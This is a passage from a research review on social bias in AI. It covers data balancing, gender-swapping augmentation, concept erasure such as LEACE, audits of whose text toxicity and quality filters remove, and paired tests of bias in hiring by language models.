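The effect of timing also differed between the two types of bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the most recent training data, so balancing the final 10% of training had a large effect. Association bias changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether it came early or late. A developer who wants to weaken the link between nursing and women therefore can't rely on a short round of balanced training at the end.

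The models became better at classifying pictures but worse at retrieval, finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the number of people in the data. Balancing removed many pictures of people, who rarely appear in the classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the pictures in one retrieval test. The loss disappeared when they used a newer model design and discarded pairs whose captions fitted the picture poorly. Balancing then raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% on a standard classification test and from 86.0% to 87.1% on a retrieval test.

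The improved version was still considerably biased. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which had a given occupation. On one collection of faces, balancing reduced the gap between the sexes for the most lopsided occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points. They conclude that developers should combine balancing with other methods.

### Swapping group terms in text

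Counterfactual data augmentation works well when gender is incidental to the sentence, as in "The engineer said she would review the code." It goes wrong when the sentence is about gender, or about a particular person:

- "She was six months pregnant" becomes "He was six months pregnant."
- "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes "Marie Curie was the first man to win a Nobel Prize."

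A model that trains on many sentences like the last two learns falsehoods. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares simple swapping with a more careful version that skips sentences containing a year or certain political and historical keywords. A language model then chooses most of the replacement words and checks that the new sentence is grammatical and plausible.

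They applied both versions to a collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles with 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). A reviewer judged 100 randomly chosen decisions for each version and attribute, counting a decision as correct if it produced a sound sentence or rightly left the original unchanged. The table also shows how much each version reduced the imbalance between groups, measured by how often words for each group appeared.

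| | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, careful | Imbalance reduced by, simple | Imbalance reduced by, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

For gender, careful swapping did better at both avoiding mistakes and reducing imbalance. For age and religion, it avoided many mistakes mainly by changing very little, so most of the imbalance stayed. The results differed because English sentences contain "he" or "she" whether or not gender matters, but people seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it is relevant. Changing "Muslims" to "Christians" in "Muslims fast during Ramadan," for example, makes the sentence false.

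Even a correct swap can have side effects. Zheng and colleagues found that swapping two groups sometimes changed a model's bias scores for other groups.

### Whether less biased text produces less biased models

Görge and colleagues then tested whether reducing bias in the data also reduced it in models. They removed strongly stereotypical sentences, swapped gender terms in the rest, and used the result to continue training three finished models, which had 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

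Models further trained on cleaned text often did better on bias tests than the original models, and many earlier studies stopped at this comparison. Görge and colleagues also trained copies of the models on a similar amount of uncleaned text, and much of the advantage shrank or vanished. On a test that uses Reddit comments, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on uncleaned text scored better than the one trained on text with simple swaps. It also scored best of all the further-trained versions on a question-answering test of bias. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on uncleaned text beat both versions trained on cleaned text on two tests. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to cleaning may therefore come from the extra training.

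Further training also lowered scores on a test of everyday reasoning, by 3.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for the largest. The smallest model's score did not fall.

A simpler test gave a clearer result. The researchers had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 stereotypically male or female occupations. After training on carefully swapped text, the models wrote more evenly about stereotypically male occupations, but their completions for stereotypically female ones leaned heavily towards women. A likely reason is that male words outnumbered female ones by about five to two in the original text, so the program mostly replaced male words with female ones. This put more women into every kind of sentence, including those about nurses. Fixing the association would require more men in sentences about nursing and more women in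 sentences about engineering, and balancing the overall count of male and female words does not ensure that.

Methods that search for group terms also miss every sentence without one. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can pick up bias against a group from training text that never names it.

### Removing a direction from word vectors

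In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied concept erasure to a widely used set of word vectors learned from Google News articles. Researchers can solve analogies with such vectors by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same calculation starting from "computer programmer" gave "homemaker".

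The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and calculated the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair. These differences mostly pointed in the same direction, which the researchers took to represent gender. They then erased this direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but kept it in gendered words such as "queen".

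They then placed the two words of each gendered pair at equal distances from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". This loses some legitimate information, such as the fact that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can also mean to exempt existing cases from a new rule.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that neutral words can also carry gender indirectly. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

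Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this indirect bias survives. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' edited vectors and a second set, by Zhao and colleagues, whose training procedure pushed gender into a single number that users could discard. They left out words that are gendered by definition. In one test, a program sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered remaining words into two clusters without any information about gender. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original gender leaning of 4,000 others.

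| | Clusters matching gender | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, before editing | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, after editing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary vectors, for comparison with Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 98.65% |
| Zhao and colleagues' vectors | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time in every case. Gender remained easy to recover because most words kept the same neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that these links matter more than links to pronouns, since a program that screens CVs could learn from stereotypically male words alone to prefer men. Their experiments show that the information was available, but not that any particular program used it.

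### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a form of concept erasure with a mathematical guarantee. An invented two-dimensional example shows how it differs from the older method. The horizontal axis is the gender direction, and the vertical axis represents another aspect of meaning. Both methods move every word onto the vertical axis, so the last two columns give only each word's height on that axis.

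| Word | Original position | Height after removing the gender direction | Height after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−2, −2) | −2 | −1 |
| receptionist | (−2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| captain | (2, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| engineer | (2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The older method moves each word horizontally. The two stereotypically male words then have heights of 0.8 and 1.2, while the others have heights of −2 and 0. The vertical axis still acts as a proxy for gender, because a cutoff of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly.

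LEACE takes account of this. The average position of the stereotypically female words is (−2, −1), and that of the stereotypically male words is (2, 1). LEACE moves each word parallel to the line between these averages, so both groups end up with an average height of zero. In more dimensions, the formula is

r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

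Belrose and colleagues proved that when the groups have equal averages, no linear predictor of the concept can have a lower expected error than one that ignores the vectors. (A linear predictor multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The proof covers all convex measures of error, including the usual ones.) They also proved that LEACE changes the vectors less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit that makes the group averages equal.

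The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear methods. In the example, the stereotypically male words now lie close to zero and the others further away on either side, so a rule based on distance from zero classifies all four words correctly. Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear classifier, so the guarantee doesn't rule out similar success against LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can protect against every nonlinear method without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data arose. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the edit.

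"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests its method on short biographies, using vectors from BERT to predict each person's profession. It measures bias as the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions.

| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

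Erasure initially removed more than half of the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, most of the gap returned. A new classifier trained on edited vectors should therefore show the smaller reduction.

The same paper erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than about a social group, from every layer of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. Erasure can therefore make a model's predictions much worse when the model relies heavily on the erased concept.

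### Why erasure leaves differences within professions

A proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, helps explain why the gap came back. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. Suppose also that a linear score calculated from the vectors averages *n* for nurses and *s* for surgeons, regardless of gender. The overall average is then 0.8*n* + 0.2*s* for women and 0.2*n* + 0.8*s* for men. LEACE makes these two averages equal, which is possible only if *n* = *s*. Any such score therefore has the same average for nurses and surgeons, so it is no use for predicting profession.

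If the edited vectors still predict profession linearly, they must therefore differ between men and women in the same profession, the groups that true positive rates compare. This result is a linear counterpart to Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem about features that hide group membership.

He and colleagues focused on privacy, particularly when hospitals share vectors calculated from medical images instead of the images themselves. In one test, the vectors were meant to help detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attempt to detect the tube from the vectors did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed who had a tube, so an auditor who ran only the first check would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

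The researchers therefore propose equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis. In the chest X-ray test, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, with about the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. However, the vectors still contain any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. In the biographies, this approach would remove differences between male and female nurses, but a vector that indicates "nurse" would still be a clue that the person is a woman. A developer has to decide whether preserving performance matters more than removing these remaining clues, a choice similar to the one between equalized odds and demographic parity.

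### Costs in truthfulness and knowledge

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) measured how several of these methods affect a model's other abilities. They applied the methods to GPT-2, Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then asked the models questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model judged whether the answers were true. Llama 2's truthfulness score fell from 80.4 to 75.5 after training on gender-swapped text, to 43.9 after religious swaps and to 39.5 after racial swaps.

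These figures are hard to interpret because a second measure moved in the opposite direction. The overlap between Llama 2's answers and human-written reference answers rose from 0.29 to 0.52 after the racial swaps. With GPT-2, removing a gender direction from sentence vectors cut the overlap from 0.42 to 0.04 but raised the truthfulness score from 35.4 to 56.8. The score probably rose because the edited model produced little intelligible text, and an answer without a clear claim is hard to mark as false. Korkmaz and colleagues found that debiased models often became vague, incoherent or unwilling to answer.

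Phi-2 showed the clearest losses on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its psychology score fell from 44.0% to 38.9% after gender swaps. Llama 2's scores fell in only 57% of the comparisons across subjects such as law, health and history. GPT-2's fell in 76%, but its original scores were only 8% to 13% on questions with up to ten options, so the changes may be mostly noise.

The benefits were hard to see in this study. Before any intervention, all three models had average toxicity scores of 0.005 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the nine models trained on swapped text, six became slightly more toxic and two slightly less. However, toxicity is a poor test of swapping because swapping is meant to balance groups.

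Korkmaz and colleagues propose training models on contrasting examples to avoid these losses. For each text, they create a good version by translating it into German, French or Spanish and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. They also create several bad versions, some toxic, some with wrong names or numbers, and some merely vague. In one source text, a wrestler took $30 from an eight-year-old boy for a games console that never arrived, and the vague summary just calls the wrestler "a great guy". Training against such summaries discourages a model from becoming inoffensive by leaving out the facts. The researchers report that their method reduced toxicity and made the output more faithful to the source across several model sizes. They also found that the older methods did less damage to larger models, but they tested only three models, which differ in more than size,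 so this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

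## Audits of whose text data filters remove

Experiments with trained models show how filtering changes a model, but few examine whose text the filter removed. Researchers can audit this without training a model, by running a filter over a collection of documents and comparing what it removes with what it keeps. These audits, which can cover millions of web pages, have often found that filters remove text by or about some minorities at higher rates than other text. Which groups lose the most text depends on the type of filter.

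### How a blocklist and a classifier decide

A blocklist only matches words. The best-known is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that it began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The developers of C4 later used it to clean their collection.

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The clinic offers sex education for gay teenagers." The filter deletes the whole page, whatever else is on it, because its word list includes "sex". It keeps a page that insults gay teenagers without using a listed word.

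A toxicity classifier calculates a score instead. In the simplest kind, each word has a weight learned from labelled examples. The program adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The weights below are invented.

| | "…for gay teenagers" | "…for local teenagers" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| "sex" | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "gay" or "local" | +1.8 | 0 |
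| All other words | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Probability of being toxic | 55% | 17% |

If the developer removes everything above 50%, the dataset loses the sentence about gay teenagers but keeps the one about local teenagers. With a cutoff of 80%, it keeps both.

"Gay" has a high weight here because, as Xu and colleagues noted, it is unusually common in the examples labelled toxic. More advanced classifiers also use word order and context, but they learn from the same kind of labels and can make the same mistake.

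### Errors about dialect

Dialect causes similar errors. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave Perspective API pairs of phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African-American English do not regard as offensive, scored 95%.

They then trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English. It also passed as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2%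 of such tweets in African-American English. A filter built on this classifier would be too strict with African-American English and too lenient with white-aligned English.

These error rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so they don't capture bias in the labels themselves. To look for such bias, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about dialect said 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers told the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the errors by giving annotators more context.

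### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It removed 21% of the words and punctuation marks, because the deleted documents were much longer on average. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

To see whose text was removed, the researchers used a program that estimates a document's dialect from its vocabulary. Its developers had trained it on tweets and census data about the places the tweets came from.

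| Most likely dialect | Share of documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, African-American English made up 0.07% of the documents and white-aligned English 97.8%.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, law, religion or infant care, and some discussed legislation on same-sex marriage.

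The dialect figures are uncertain because the program used to identify African-American English often mislabeled text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the dialect, all trained in linguistics, to check documents that the program had assigned to it. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the program had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% removal rate therefore covers both real African-American English and pages that merely share some of its vocabulary, and the true rate for the dialect could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues' own counts imply a removal rate of 37%, but those counts come from the same program.

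Much of the remaining text also represented the dialect poorly. The speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found its features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. At least 12% of the documents that the program had assigned to the dialect overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Keeping more documents of this kind would raise the dialect's share of the data but could teach a model a caricature of it.

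### Filters for quality and language

Developers also filter for quality, usually with a classifier that scores how closely a document resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia. These filters remove far more text than most toxicity filters, so they can have a larger effect on who is represented, even though they do not target harmful content.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to documents classified as African-American English than to those classified as white-aligned English. Most of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of conversations in African-American English than to tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so the choice of sources may affect how much of the dialect ends up in training data more than the choice of filter does.

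In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whose websites such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used those pages to identify the owner's occupation, interests and location. One filter, modelled on GPT-3's, gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. When they set it to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Across five quality filters, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

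Filters meant to keep only English text also removed pages from Asia more often. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages did mix languages, but in others the filter misclassified English text containing foreign names as another language. Contrary to expectation, pages by individuals generally fared better than those by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

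Quality scores can also depend on style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting documents in Wikipedia's style would get about 7% of them past a popular filter for educational value that would otherwise exclude them.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit C4 because its developers published their filtering rules and other researchers released the data. Such openness has become unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets, the most recent from about the end of 2024, to see whether they described how the developers removed harmful text.

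The review describes three phases in how developers have handled harmful text. The developers of early models such as BERT relied on sources they considered trustworthy and did not filter for harm. After researchers drew attention to the problem around 2021, several developers published both their filters and their data. Most later reports disclose neither. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that "reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", without specifying them. The review lists ten models or model families whose reports describe no filtering for harm, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, though their developers may still have filtered the data. Dolma, the dataset behind the OLMo models, is one of the exceptions to this lack of disclosure, and its developers also checked how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects.

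The audits cover published filters, and nobody outside the leading companies can tell how closely these resemble the filters those companies use now.

### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each, taken from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They searched the pages for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and found about 128,000 mentions per sample. They sorted the people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

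| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
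| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Their main finding is that filters for harmful content systematically make women less visible in training data. The first five rows broadly support this, although the gap for Perspective API is negligible and Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women. But the quality filters removed far more text and affected men more than women.

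Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions. The C4 blocklist would lower that share to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably raise women's share but reduce the number of times they are mentioned by about a third.

Stranisci and Hardmeier give less weight to the quality filters because these filters are poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that another filter flagged as harmful. This is a good reason not to rely on quality filters for safety, but it does not change how many mentions of men and women they remove.

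Pornography explains part of the gap between men and women. The C4 blocklist most often matched words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude", and "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad. Other matches are harder to defend, such as "married to", which was one of Hatebase's most frequent matches and is common in ordinary biographies.

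The classifiers also flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged, so what counts as harmful depends on which classifier a developer chooses.

The test counted only people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it missed phrases like "gay teenagers". It also applied the blocklist to single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted whole documents, which removes much more text.

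### Filters and guardrails compared

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, covered general references to gender and nationality as well as named people. It ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. HateBERT, the only filter not in the earlier audit, is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was built by a group of researchers. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

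| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist used for C4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
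| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Four of the seven systems flagged sentences about transgender people much more often than sentences about cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). The other three showed little difference or flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not mean that a filter would delete three quarters of what the web contains about transgender people. Suppose a collection has 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 10,000 about cisgender people. The filters flag 100 of the sentences about transgender people, 80 of them because of the blocklist, and 200 of those about cisgender people, 100 of them because of the blocklist. By this method, the blocklist's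 rates are 80% for transgender people and 50% for cisgender people. But as a share of all the sentences about each group, it flagged fewer of those about transgender people (0.8%) than of those about cisgender people (1%). The real gap across all sentences may well be in the reported direction, but the published rates cannot establish it.

This selection strongly affects how much the guardrails flag. Each one flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged.

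The four high rates for transgender people are also not independent findings. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the C4 blocklist (an agreement score of about 0.5 out of 1), so they may be flagging text largely because of the same sexual vocabulary.

The near-total flagging of Central America needs even more caution. Stranisci and colleagues give no cause for it, and report only that every region they analysed had at least 50 sentences. Hatebase's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, because in a smaller group a single flagged sentence would round to more than 0.2%. The blocklist's rate is high partly because every sentence had to be flagged by at least one filter. The other three filters together flagged at most 8.7% of these sentences, so the blocklist must have flagged at least 91%. The guardrails' agreement suggests that much of the text really was sexual. It could,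 for instance, have come from a few pornographic or escort sites that repeated the name of a country. The statistical test would not reveal this, because it treats every sentence as separate evidence. Until someone checks how many websites the sentences came from, the result is weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of what guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept was a film or book review that mentioned an African-American drag queen and the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, flagged by the Dolma classifier, explained how doctors examine warts.

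The 88.5% doesn't apply to flagged text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Obvious abuse was therefore probably rarer in the sample than in everything the filters flag. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, but the task was hard. One student recommended removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, while an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was marked for keeping because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

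### From deleted text to a worse model

The audits also contain evidence in favour of filtering. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the filter was meant to catch. Deas and colleagues' annotators found fewer stereotypes and less inappropriate text in C4 after blocklist filtering, although they hardly agreed about which texts these were. Lucy and colleagues add that some writers would rather have their work left out of training data.

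Many of the losses are also small. The Dolma classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women, and a model trained on the remaining 99.1% may be practically the same as one trained on all of them. A removal rate of around 40% for a dialect that makes up about 0.1% of the documents is more worrying, because it leaves a model few examples to learn from.

None of these audits tested a model trained on the filtered data. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a "direct consequence" of such filtering, but they did not train a model to check. Experiments that did train models support this prediction for heavy filtering with a toxicity classifier, but give less reason to expect much damage from a filter that removes a few sentences in a thousand.

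The number of documents is also an imperfect guide to what a group needs from a model. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that write in white mainstream English. For those users, a model should understand African-American English without necessarily writing it, and counting documents cannot show whether the model will understand it.

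## Tests of deployed models in hiring, dialect and image generation

Audits of training data show what a filter removes, but not how the finished model treats people. Researchers can test this even when the developer keeps the training data secret, by giving the model two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name or a dialect, and comparing the answers. In hiring, the results conflict on which groups models favour. When asked to decide whom to interview, most models released since 2024 have shown either no clear preference or a small one for women and Black applicants.

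### How a paired test works

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. They answer real job advertisements with invented applications that are equally good but carry different names, then count the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 American job postings, they wrote four pairs of applicant profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

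The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in interview rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. An earlier experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

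The average gap can be small even when changing the applicant's name changes many decisions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.01 points on average, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. In many of those pairs it accepted only the white applicant. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, since two different white names might also have produced different answers.

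Because everything else in a pair is the same, a consistent gap must come from the names. But the model may be responding to something other than race itself, because a name also hints at a person's age and social class, and some names are much more common than others in the training text. The test measures only whether a model treats equally qualified people alike. A model can pass it and still violate demographic parity, because real applicants from different groups may have different qualifications.

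Comparing two groups also misses anything that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) avoided this problem by including résumés without a name. It found that one version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

### Why hiring studies disagree

Four studies show how much the results depend on the model and the task. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a program can compare them. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had chatbots choose between two CVs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked models whether to interview a single applicant. *Before a Human Reads the Name*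 (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate what an applicant should earn.

| Study | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%; male names in 51.9% and female names in 11.1% |
| Rozado | 22 chatbots | Choose the better of two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
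| Karvonen and Marks | 3 commercial and 4 open models | Decide whether to interview one applicant | With realistic details added, interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black or female applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older chatbots | Estimate a salary | Estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |

These percentages are not comparable. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of tests in which white names had a statistically significant advantage, whatever the size of that advantage. Rozado's 56.9% is the share of individual choices that went to women, so 50% would mean no preference.

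Wilson and Caliskan put names at the top of 554 résumés and had three models rank them against job descriptions in nine occupations. The ranking used the cosine similarity between each résumé's vector and the job description's. White men's names appeared in the top 10% more often than Black men's in all 27 combinations of model and occupation.

But the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they switched to white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding to how familiar a name was. That would still harm people with rare names, but it is weak evidence of a preference for white people. Embedding models have also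 probably had less of the post-training that discourages chatbots from giving prejudiced answers.

Rozado had 22 chatbots choose between pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither sex had better CVs overall. All 22 models chose women more often. When the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible. A forced choice between two similar candidates can reveal a preference that is too weak to change a score.

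Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. *Fragile preferences* measured a similar effect in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which chose women 54.8% of the time and the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time. If each order was equally common, women in the favoured position won about 98% of the time and men about 88%. An employer who used this model without varying the order would select candidates mostly by their place in the list.

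The preference for women also depends on whether being chosen is good for the person. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in many situations. When being chosen was good, as with a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked women 56.4% of the time. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, they picked men and women almost equally often (men 51.3% of the time). If the models simply rated women as more capable, they should also have picked women for layoffs much less often than men. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

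Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. GPT-4o mini's salary estimates were on average $899 higher for the male versions. *Fragile preferences* found that the same model slightly favoured women when choosing between candidates, so which sex a model favours can depend on the task.

The salary gap comes from the wording of the résumés as well as the applicant's stated gender. The male versions included words such as "technical", and the female versions words such as "understanding". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four.

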